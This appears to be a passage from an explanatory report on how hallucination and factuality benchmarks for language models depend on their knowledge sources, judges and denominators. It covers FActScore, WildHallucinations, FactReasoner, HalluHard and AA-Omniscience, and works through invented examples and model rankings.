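Some of this range comes from splitting answers into claims badly. Two annotators examined every claim from three of the answers and found that only 14 of the 75 from FActScore's method were valid, compared with 28 of 39 from MedScore's and 9 of 10 from VeriScore's. Many of the invalid claims were ones that no medical source could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor." Others had lost a condition. For example, FActScore's method produced the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence about what to do "if the tests are rare or uncommon". Three answers are a small sample, but FActScore's method also had the lowest score against every source. VeriScore's high scores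 rest on fewer claims, about four per answer compared with 14 for MedScore's method. VeriScore's method found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those out of its average.

The last two columns give the clearest comparison of sources, because the same model judged the claims in both. With MedScore's splitting, the score was 93% against the doctor's reply and 63% against the medical literature. The reply supported nearly every claim because the answers were rewrites of it. It even supported remarks about the individual patient, which no textbook would mention. The 93% is therefore closer to a faithfulness score, since a rewrite that repeated a doctor's mistake would still pass. With the medical literature, the judge's main error was rejecting true claims because the search had found no relevant passage. It also wrongly accepted some claims that were so vague that many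 passages seemed to fit them.

The two memory columns differ by 52 points for FActScore's claims. GPT-4o rejected many of the invalid claims, while OpenBioLLM accepted most of them. A score based on "the model's own knowledge" therefore depends on which model is used.

Huang and colleagues also scored health answers written by members of the public on Yahoo! Answers, which they describe as generally lower in quality. When MedScore split the answers into claims and GPT-4o checked them from memory, the public's answers scored 82% and the doctors' rewritten replies scored 70%. Against the medical literature, the public's answers scored 61%, slightly below the doctors' 63%, so the choice of source decided which set looked more accurate. One possible reason is that the doctors' replies contain more remarks about individual patients, which GPT-4o tends to reject.

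A memory-based judge can also reverse a ranking of models. In the original FActScore study, human annotators who checked Wikipedia gave PerplexityAI the highest score of the three systems. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the same biographies from memory, PerplexityAI came last with 74.8%, behind InstructGPT with 82.1% and ChatGPT with 90.1%. ChatGPT probably accepted its own mistakes as true, and its memory may have lacked some of the facts that PerplexityAI had looked up.

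### True claims that the source doesn't cover

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a source can make a more accurate model look worse. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true. Let c be the share of its true claims that the source supports, and f the share of its false claims that the judge wrongly accepts. Then

expected score = pc + (1 − p)f

The first term is for true claims that pass the check and the second is for false claims that slip through. Here are two invented models with the same f:

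| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims (p) | 80% | 90% |
| True claims that the source supports (c) | 95% | 70% |
| False claims accepted (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected score | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% | 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 63.5% |

Model B makes half as many false claims as model A but scores 13.5 points lower. This could happen if A sticks to famous facts that any encyclopedia contains, while B adds correct details from specialist books.

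If s is the score, rearranging the formula gives the share of true claims:

p = (s − f) ÷ (c − f)

For model B, this is (0.635 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or 90%. But someone who measured c only for model A and applied its 95% to model B would calculate 0.585 ÷ 0.90 and conclude that 65% of B's claims were true. So c has to be measured separately for each model. It also has to be measured for each topic, since a source might cover nearly everything a model writes about film stars and very little of what it writes about local politicians.

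If two models do have the same c and f, their ranking is correct but the gap between them shrinks. With c at 70% and f at 5%, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6.5-point difference in score.

In practice, c depends on what the source contains, whether the search finds the right passage, and whether the judge recognises that the passage supports the claim. If a source contains 95% of a model's true claims, the search finds evidence for 85% of those, and the judge accepts 95% of the claims for which the search found evidence, then c is about 77%.

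If the doctors' replies were entirely correct, about 93% of the claims in the rewritten medical answers would be true. If f were 5%, a score of 63% against the medical literature would then put c at about 67%. This estimate is uncertain because doctors make mistakes and some of the claims were about patients rather than medicine.

Measuring c directly requires a set of claims already known to be true. An easier way is to take a sample of the claims that failed, check them by hand against a wider range of sources, and count how many are true. If this share is u, and the share of supported claims that are actually false is v, then

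p = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u

In a sample of 100 unsupported claims from each model, about 17 of model A's and 74 of model B's would be true. That would be enough to show that B's low score was mostly due to the knowledge source.

### How much does Wikipedia miss?

Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about people in the two rarest categories and that Wikipedia did not support. Three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia didn't mention but Google Books listed. They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information about people that they could find elsewhere.

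Three out of 30 is 10%, but with such a small sample the real share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Even 10% matters when most facts are unsupported. For the most obscure people in the study, Wikipedia supported only 16% of ChatGPT's facts. If a tenth of the remaining 84% were true, the share of true facts would be about 24%, and Wikipedia would cover only about two-thirds of them. For the most famous people, Wikipedia supported 80% of the facts, and the same correction would raise the share of true facts only to 82%. Wikipedia's gaps therefore explain only a small part of the drop from famous to obscure people, which would still be from 82% to 24%.

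This check included only people who have a Wikipedia page, and users often ask about things that don't. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names from a million real chatbot conversations. The names ranged from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to a driving school and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. The researchers found no Wikipedia page for 52% of them.

Zhao and colleagues built a separate knowledge source for each name from the top ten Google results. They removed pages that were invalid or behind a paywall, which left about six per name. They then asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject and scored the paragraphs with FActScore's method. The models consistently hallucinated more about subjects without Wikipedia pages. Scores also varied by topic, with GPT-3.5 scoring 92% on places but 80% on people.

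A test limited to Wikipedia subjects would therefore cover only the easier half of what these users asked about. The lower scores on the other half could mean that the models know less about those subjects (a lower p), that the collected pages contain fewer of the true facts about them (a lower c), or both. Suppose p drops from 90% to 85% and c from 95% to 85%, with f at 5%. The score falls from 86% to 73%, but only about five of those 13 points reflect a less accurate model. Zhao and colleagues inspected the pages for 100 subjects and confirmed that the searches had found relevant ones, but this doesn't show how many true facts the pages lacked. They also removed any subject with no usable pages, so the benchmark leaves out the cases where coverage is worst.

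Coverage may also affect the comparison between models with and without web search. Sonar-Large, a Perplexity model that combines Llama-3-70B with web search, scored 85.2%, while Llama-3-70B alone scored 87.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval isn't enough to eliminate hallucinations. They may well be right, since Sonar-Large hallucinated less when they turned its web access off. However, a model that searches the web can find true facts on pages outside the ten that the researchers collected, and the judge would mark those facts as unsupported. Sonar-Large also wrote about 41 facts per answer, compared with 30 for Llama-3-70B, so it had more chances to include a fact that the pages didn't mention.

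### Does Google give a different score from Wikipedia?

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, checked the same claims against Wikipedia and Google, retrieving three results per claim from Wikipedia and five from Google. One set of claims came from 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels from the FActScore study. Another came from a Llama model's answers to 200 questions from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum about history. They tested several ways of judging each claim from the retrieved results, including their own method, FactReasoner, which weighs all the retrieved passages together.

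| Answers | Judging method | Supported by Wikipedia | Supported by Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | FActScore's prompt | 59% | 73% |
| Biographies | VeriScore's prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Biographies | FactReasoner | 60% | 77% |
| History answers | FActScore's prompt | 69% | 82% |
| History answers | FactReasoner | 44% | 75% |
| History answers | DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 69% |

Switching from Wikipedia to Google raised every score, by between 13 and 34 points. It could also change the gap between two sets of answers. According to FactReasoner, the biographies were 16 points more accurate than the history answers with Wikipedia as the source, but only two points more accurate with Google. The source also affected how much the judging method mattered. With Wikipedia, VeriScore's prompt, which is strict about what counts as support, gave the biographies a score 21 points lower than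 FActScore's prompt did. With the richer evidence from Google, the two prompts gave almost equal scores.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Human annotators had found that 62% of the facts in the biographies were supported, and all three methods gave scores above that with Google. Marinescu and colleagues think the Google results were noisier and led the judge to accept more false claims. In the formula, Google raised f as well as c.

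However, the human annotators had used Wikipedia, so a true claim that only Google could confirm would count as a mistake. The check of 30 facts gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The real share of true facts would be about 66% if a tenth of the unsupported facts were true, and about 72% if 27% were, which is the top of the plausible range. Even 72% is below FactReasoner's 77%, though close to the results for the two older prompts, so FactReasoner probably accepted too many false claims with Google.

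Nobody knows what share of the claims in the history answers is true. Marinescu and colleagues attribute the low Wikipedia scores to poor coverage, because the questions range over more topics than biographies do. This is plausible, but without human labels we can't tell how many of the extra claims that passed when checked against Google were true.

In preliminary tests, *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's method and found almost no difference between the two sources. This may be because LongFact's questions are about well-documented subjects, which Wikipedia is most likely to cover.

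The high correlations between the two checkers' counts are also weaker evidence that the two sources agree than they seem, because counts can be highly correlated without being equal. If Wikipedia supported exactly ten fewer claims than Google in every answer, the correlation would be 1, but every model's precision would be lower with Wikipedia.

*FactAlign* also used Wikipedia to train its models, rewarding answers with many supported claims. This could reduce false statements, as intended, but it could also teach the models to favor facts that Wikipedia contains, which would raise c without making them more truthful. A test against Wikipedia can't distinguish these effects, but a test against a different source could.

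### Checking facts in other languages

Wikipedia's language editions vary greatly in size. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, tested whether other editions could replace the English one. They translated articles from eight editions into English and used them to check the labelled ChatGPT biographies. The French, Spanish and German editions gave fairly small errors, while the Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean editions gave larger ones.

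The length of the articles explained much of the difference, since longer articles gave smaller errors. In a second test, the researchers picked 100 people with especially long articles in each language and compared these with the English articles on the same people. The gap in length was still large:

| Edition | Average length of article, translated into English | Average length of the English article on the same people |
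|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 words | 5,724 words |
| Spanish | 3,354 words | 6,896 words |
| Bengali | 2,772 words | 5,830 words |
| Korean | 1,521 words | 5,144 words |
| Swahili | 866 words | 5,003 words |

Combining editions reduced the error to nearly zero, both with all eight non-English editions and with the European ones alone. The combined Asian editions still had an error of about 20 points. This approach is most useful for people who have no English article, such as many local politicians, but it fails if the only article about someone is short.

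The English edition also had an error close to zero, partly because the human annotators had used English Wikipedia to label the facts. If the Korean edition correctly supported a fact that the English one lacked, the comparison would count this as an error for the Korean edition. The study shows how closely verdicts based on other editions match those based on the English one, which may differ from how accurate those verdicts are.

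The same problem affects comparisons of a model's accuracy across languages. Shafayat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for biographies of national leaders in nine languages, translated the answers into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. GPT-4 scored about 62% in English, Spanish, German and Swahili, but only 49% in Chinese and Korean. Some of this gap could be due to coverage, because when GPT-4 writes in Korean, it may include details that are common in Korean texts but missing from English Wikipedia. Translation errors probably don't explain the gap, since translating labelled English biographies into other languages and back changed the average error in the score by only a few points.

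GPT-4 also scored highest on leaders from the Americas in six of the nine languages. Shafayat and colleagues see this as a bias in the model, although they acknowledge that Wikipedia also has a Western bias, which could produce the same pattern. They cite a study by Mirza and colleagues in which GPT models judged whether statements were true or false and did better on facts about richer regions. This result suggests that at least part of the bias is real, because a true-or-false test doesn't depend on whether an encyclopedia mentions what a model wrote.

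### When sources contradict each other

FActScore's formula assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, but sometimes it does. PerplexityAI's output said that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a first-time director. The text of Wikipedia's article made the same claim, citing a news article that didn't support it, but a table in the Wikipedia article listed just one award. Min and colleagues found that the table was right, and the annotator had marked the claim as unsupported. An automatic judge that received only the passage of text would have accepted it. The claim was one of 30 unsupported facts they examined, so such cases seem to be rare in biographies. That sample can't show how often Wikipedia is wrong, though, because a false claim that matched an error in Wikipedia would usually count as supported and never enter the sample.

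Web search makes conflicts between sources more likely because it returns pages by many writers. Marinescu and colleagues designed FactReasoner to weigh these conflicts instead of leaving them to the judge. It first gives each claim a 50% chance of being true and each retrieved passage a 99% chance. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and FactReasoner combines these estimates.

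In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that the claim is true is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 32%, and the claim fails. The researchers then add a third passage, which has no bearing on the claim but contradicts the second passage. This makes the second passage less credible, so the chance that the claim is true rises to 59% and the claim passes.

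A user can also give less reliable websites a starting probability below 99%, which is useful when a search returns both a medical journal and an anonymous blog. The score then depends on someone's judgment of how reliable each website is.

In the tests, the version of FactReasoner that models conflicts between passages gave nearly the same results as a simpler version that only compares each claim with all the passages, because most of the related passages agreed with each other. FactReasoner's advantage on the biographies came mainly from using passages retrieved for one claim to check the others. Modelling conflicts might matter more on disputed subjects, which these tests didn't focus on.

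Another approach is to rank the sources and use them in order. Huang and colleagues (not the *MedScore* team) do this in the UFO framework, which turns each fact into a question and an expected answer. A language model looks for the answer in the first source and moves on to the next only if it finds nothing. This avoids having to reconcile different answers, but if the first source gives a wrong answer, the framework uses it even when every other source is right.

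They tested five combinations of sources on several kinds of text and compared how reliably the resulting scores separated one model from another. For most question-answering tasks, human-written evidence and reference documents worked best. For news, search results and a language model's knowledge were enough. In one task, where models answer questions using retrieved documents, human-written evidence and reference documents were interchangeable. However, a measure can separate models consistently and still rank them wrongly. In the earlier example, a source that covers 95% of model A's true claims and 70% of model B's would reliably rank the less accurate model first.

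### A fixed source or the live web?

Because facts change, the verdict on an answer can depend on when the knowledge source was last updated. *HalluLens* gives the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. A Wikipedia snapshot from 2023 would support the answer, but a live web search would contradict it.

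*HalluLens* argues that both verdicts can be useful because they measure different things. It defines hallucination as a conflict with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt, and factuality as agreement with the world. By these definitions, the Tokyo answer is neither factual nor a hallucination. A search tool would help with outdated answers, while teaching the model to say "I don't know" would help with invented ones. For its test of long answers, *HalluLens* therefore uses only Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training, and avoids live web search.

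A fixed source also lets researchers repeat a test with the same evidence, so a change in a model's score can't come from a change in the search results. *FactAlign* uses Wikipedia partly for this reason.

Wikipedia is only a small part of what models learn from. If a model correctly repeats a fact from a book, but the fact isn't in Wikipedia, *HalluLens* counts it as a hallucination, even though it agrees with the training data. Testing the paper's definition of hallucination properly would require searching the training data, which most companies don't publish. Using Wikipedia is practical, but the test then measures only whether Wikipedia supports the model's claims.

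Fixed sources also become less fair to newer models. *FactAlign* was published in 2024 but used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, and the original FActScore tool uses one from April 2023. A current model that correctly describes a politician's latest job will lose points when checked against either copy, while an older model that gives the previous job will not. Updating the copy fixes this, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the researchers also rescore the older models. Rescoring an old model's saved answers would penalise it for claims that became outdated after it wrote them.

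The better knowledge source depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answers today needs current evidence, because an outdated answer can do as much harm as an invented one. A researcher testing whether a new training method reduces made-up facts is better off with a fixed source, as long as all the models' training data covers the same period.

### What to report with a score

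A model's precision score is hard to interpret without knowing which source its claims were checked against. *HalluLens* reports 71% precision for GPT-4o, using a judge that saw five Wikipedia passages per claim. *WildHallucinations* reports 92%, using a judge that drew on web pages collected for each subject. In OpenAI's test on LongFact's questions about objects, a judge that could browse the web rated about 99% of the model's claims correct. The tests also used different questions, judges and ways of splitting answers into claims, so the source explains only part of the gap.

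Huang and colleagues recommend using several splitting methods, sources and models instead of relying on one score. Comparing the results shows how much they depend on each choice, but not which score is closest to the truth. Averaging their 12 results would be meaningless, because some are low mainly due to invalid claims and others are high because the judge accepted almost anything.

At a minimum, a report should name the источник and give its date. For Wikipedia, that means the language edition and the date of the copy. For web search, it means the search engine, the dates of the searches, the number of results per claim, and whether the judge read whole pages or only snippets. The report should also state how many subjects the researchers dropped for lack of evidence, what they told the judge to do when sources disagreed, and whether they translated the answers.

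Claims that the source contradicts should have their own figure, separate from claims it doesn't mention. A high share of unmentioned claims is a warning that coverage may be poor. The most useful addition, though, is a hand-checked sample of unsupported claims for each model and topic. For the invented model B, the report could read:

A copy of English Wikipedia from 1 March 2026 supported 63.5% of the claims, contradicted 3% and did not mention 33.5%. We checked 100 of the unsupported claims by hand against other sources, and 74 were true.

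A reader could then add 74% of the unsupported claims to the supported ones and estimate that about 90% of model B's claims were true. With a random sample of 100 unsupported claims, the margin of error would be about three points either way. That is precise enough to show that model B is more accurate than model A, even though model B originally scored 63.5% and model A scored 77%.

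## Which errors does each method catch, and do the methods agree?

Each of the three methods checks a text against something different, so the same fault can lower one score and leave another unchanged. Suppose a hospital publishes this (invented) report of a trial:

Migraine affects about one in 70 people. We gave 400 adults with migraine either ibuprofen or a placebo. Two hours later, the pain had eased for 45% of the ibuprofen group and 26% of the placebo group. Ibuprofen gave some participants stomach pain. Twelve participants left the trial early because their clinic closed. People who have had a stomach ulcer should not take ibuprofen.

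The first sentence has a misprint, since migraine affects about one in seven people. A model then summarises the report for patients:

> Migraine affects about one in 70 people. Ibuprofen has been on sale in Britain since 1969. In this trial of 400 adults, it eased the pain of 45% of those who took it, compared with 26% of those on a placebo. Twelve participants left early because the drug gave them stomach pain.

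The summary has four faults. It repeats the misprint, and it adds the 1969 date, which is true but isn't in the report. It joins two true facts, the twelve departures and the stomach pain, with a false "because". It also leaves out the warning about ulcers.

### One summary, three scores

For the atomic-fact score, we assume the knowledge source contains general medical reference works and the trial's entry in a public register, which lists its results and side effects. A splitter might find seven facts in the summary: how common migraine is, the 1969 date, the 400 adults, the two percentages, the twelve departures and the stomach pain. The judge rejects only the first, so the score is 6/7, or 86%. Splitting removes the false "because", as it often does with causal links, and the judge never considers the ulcer warning because the summary doesn't mention it. If the knowledge source also included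 the trial report, a search could return the misprinted sentence, and the judge might then accept the first fact too.

For the faithfulness score, a judge compares each of the four sentences with the report. The misprint passes because the report has the same number. The 1969 sentence fails. The last sentence should fail too, since the report gives a different reason for the departures. A weak judge might still accept it because nearly everything in it also appears in the report. Two of the four pass, so the score is 50%.

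For the third method, suppose a doctor lists four facts that patients need: the number of participants, the two percentages, the risk of stomach pain and the ulcer warning. The summary contains three of them, so it scores 75%. It gets credit for its false last sentence because it mentions stomach pain. The doctor could have caught the misprint only by thinking in advance to list the correct figure for migraine.

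| Fault | Atomic-fact score | Faithfulness score | Expert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detail that isn't in the report | Accepts it | Penalises it | Ignores it |
| Error copied from the report | Penalises it | Accepts it | Ignores it |
| True facts with a false causal link | Accepts both facts | Penalises it | Gives credit for the stomach pain |
| Missing warning | Misses it | Misses it | Penalises it |
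| Total | 86% | 50% | 75% |

Only one method penalises each fault. And whether the 1969 date is a fault at all depends on whether the model's instructions allowed additions.

An edit can also raise one method's score while lowering the others. For example, deleting the second and last sentences of the summary removes the false causal link. The atomic-fact score falls from 86% to 75%, because the deleted sentences contained three supported facts. The expert list's score falls from 75% to 50%, because the summary no longer mentions stomach pain. The faithfulness score rises from 50% to 100%, even though one of the two remaining sentences is false.

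One remedy is to combine methods. In the Harvey legal test, for example, Artificial Analysis uses both a list of criteria and a check against the case documents. For the trial summary, that combination would catch the missing warning, the false link and possibly the 1969 date. It would still miss the misprint, because it matches the document.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, also combines methods by checking small claims against the sources a model cites. It tests models in conversations, where an early mistake can affect later answers.

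The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal AI tools, and a language model wrote 50 more based on past California bar exams. The questions on research come from papers published by 2023, so that the models would have seen them in training. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

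Each conversation has three turns. After the subject model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up that fits the conversation so far, then does so once more. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For the three subjects other than coding, the judging works like this:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer.
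2. The judge searches Google for the cited source. After each search it decides whether it has enough evidence, and it can search up to five times.
3. It opens the most promising results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It gives two verdicts, one on whether the source exists and matches the citation, and one on whether the source supports everything the claim attributes to it.

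A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Even a real case with the wrong year fails the first check, and a description that is only partly supported fails the second.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole response and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. An example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which sounds plausible but isn't a function in the Python library pandas. The coding rate is therefore the percentage of responses flagged, and the benchmark's overall average combines it with three rates that are percentages of claims.

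To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects, which gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model, and all 200 coding conversations. These are some of the hallucination rates:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
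| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |

These rates are far higher than those on older tests. For example, GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact's questions without web access. HalluHard's questions cover more obscure material, and a claim must be both true and correctly sourced, so a true statement with an invented citation counts as a hallucination.

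Web search halved Opus 4.5's average rate. It also changed the ranking, since GPT-5.2 was ahead by six points without search and behind by eight with it. On research questions, search made both models much better at citing real sources, but not equally good at describing them:

| Research questions | Source doesn't exist or doesn't match | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
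| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the kinds of sources each model chose. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Opus's lead may therefore come partly from choosing sources it could read rather than from knowing more about research.

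Search didn't help in every subject. With search, Opus 4.5's coding rate rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's coding rate with search was much lower than Opus's, which narrows the gap between their overall averages because coding makes up a quarter of each. On the other three subjects, Opus averages 31% and GPT-5.2 averages 46%.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns for legal, research and medical questions. Earlier answers remain in a model's context, and the models sometimes repeated incorrect citations from them. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning reused about 20% of the incorrect references from its first answers, although most models reused less than 10%. In coding, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

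Reasoning before answering generally helped, but more reasoning wasn't always better. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level.

HalluHard misses some of the same errors as the faithfulness score. If the migraine summary cited the trial report after every sentence, the misprint would pass and the missing warning would go undetected. The 1969 date would fail with that citation but pass with a citation to a good history of medicine. A false statement without a citation could go unchecked, since the judge extracts only claims that have one. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims per answer keeps the comparison fair when some models write more than others. Sampling does stop long answers from dominating the total, but a model that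 makes only safe claims will still get a lower hallucination rate than one that gives useful detail.

### Why the judge needs the whole document

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently checked the claims in ten answers to research questions. Checking just over 120 claims took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues then compared the labels the students agreed on with those from three automatic judges, including SAFE, which reads only search snippets, and an OpenAI model with web search.

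| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists and matches | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE did about as well as a person at checking whether a source exists, because a title and a list of authors fit into a search snippet. It did worst at checking whether a source supports a claim. In one case, a model cited a physics review for the claim that leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, could contribute to a rare particle decay. HalluHard's judge opened the review, found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim. SAFE found only that the review was about leptoquarks in general and rejected the claim.

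Missing context like this explained half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the judges differed in how closely a claim had to match the source's wording. Access to full documents therefore explains only part of the HalluHard judge's advantage, which is itself only six percentage points, or around seven of about 120 claims.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is if most claims have the same label. SAFE did much worse on the deep research reports that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues collected, where it rejected most of the supported claims. The longer evidence matters most for true claims about details, which a judge tends to reject without it.

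HalluHard's judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a citation because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the claim included sample questions for physics students that weren't in the book, although the students who checked the claim accepted it as a fair paraphrase. It was too lenient about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", where it accepted a claim that the court had stated a general rule about puns. The human checker couldn't find that rule in the judgment.

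That checker reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the checker assessed the judge's decisions instead of labelling the claims from scratch. If the judge is wrong about 12% of claims and all its errors go in one direction, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate of 18% or 42%. Its errors go both ways, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but a gap of two or three points between models on HalluHard is still weak evidence of a real difference.

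### Why two benchmarks can rank the same models differently

In mid-2026, HalluHard and AA-Omniscience seemed to contradict each other about two models. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 28% for Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Other reports gave HalluHard rates without web search in the opposite order, with 74.8% for GLM-5.2 and 59.7% for Fable 5.

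Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) confirms the first figure, at 28.1%. The 48% for Fable 5 is less certain. The Decoder reported 55% when the model came out in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63.6% by September. GLM-5.2 still has the lower rate, but the gap may be much larger than 20 points. The HalluHard paper predates both models, so it can't confirm the other pair of figures. It reports a similar gap between earlier models from the same companies, with 77.1% for GLM-4.7 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

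The reversal is easier to understand with all of the AA-Omniscience results in view. The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers, but together with the accuracy it gives the share of all answers that were wrong:

| Model and version of the benchmark | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (version 1) | 25.1% | 21% | 28.1% | 45% |
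| Claude Fable 5 (version 1) | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1) | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all the questions. GLM-5.2 has the lower hallucination rate because it failed to answer far more questions correctly and abstained on most of those. The last column counts only the answers each model gave, and GLM-5.2 does worse on that measure. Almost half of its answers were wrong, compared with a quarter of Fable 5's.

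HalluHard's rate resembles the last column because it divides the wrong claims by all the claims the model made. Its claim extractor skips statements such as "I would need to check the source", and its judge doesn't count them as hallucinations, so an abstention changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. On AA-Omniscience, each abstention adds to the denominator and so lowers the hallucination rate. This difference alone could reverse the order of the two models between the tests, even if each model behaved the same way on both.

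Models probably behave differently on AA-Omniscience and HalluHard. GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of AA-Omniscience's short questions, where the prompt encourages abstaining. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less when they write long answers, so GLM-5.2's caution may help it less on HalluHard. In a separate test with 350 short questions, they also found that models often recognised invented artworks and papers and declined to describe them, but were more likely to guess about real ones that were obscure. This may be because the training data contains a little information about obscure items, enough for a model to produce a guess. HalluHard has many questions about such items.

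The units also differ: a typical AA-Omniscience answer is a single name or number, while a HalluHard claim needs a correct citation and a correct description of what the source says. Without web search, a model must therefore have memorized a great deal of published material to do well on HalluHard. Fable 5's higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience suggests that it has memorized more facts, which should help. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy rises strongly with size among open models, and suggests that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

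Some of Fable 5's results come from an older model, though. In the launch test, a safety mechanism passed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Claude Opus 4.8. According to arrowtsx.dev, Opus 4.8 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so these questions may have lowered Fable 5's rate a little.

The denominator also makes the rate unstable for a model that answers most questions correctly. At launch, Fable 5 had an Omniscience Index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, which together imply that it answered about 61% of questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. By September the figures were 65% and 22%. The share of wrong answers rose by less than one percentage point, but the hallucination rate rose by almost nine, mainly because the rate is divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, and that number had fallen. The 48% could come from a different setting, since Jackson and colleagues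 list some models at several levels of reasoning effort.

Ratios between hallucination rates are even easier to misread. The blog's description says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. If GPT-5.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, for example, it would get 34% wrong, about 1.6 times as many as GLM-5.2.

### Newer models

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nine points higher than Fable 5's, but about the same share of each model's answers is wrong. Fable 5.1 attempts 93.4% of the questions, so it gains some correct answers and some wrong ones. These cancel out in the Omniscience Index, where the two models are level. Whether the newer model is worse, the same or better therefore depends on which of the benchmark's measures is used.

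Gemini 4 Carbon's advantage over Fable 5.1 is more secure because its share of wrong answers is much lower with either denominator. Artificial Analysis now weights accuracy twice as heavily as a low hallucination rate in its general Intelligence Index. With those weights, Fable 5 would score about 56 out of 100 on the version 1 results and GLM-5.2 about 41, even though GLM-5.2 has the lower hallucination rate.

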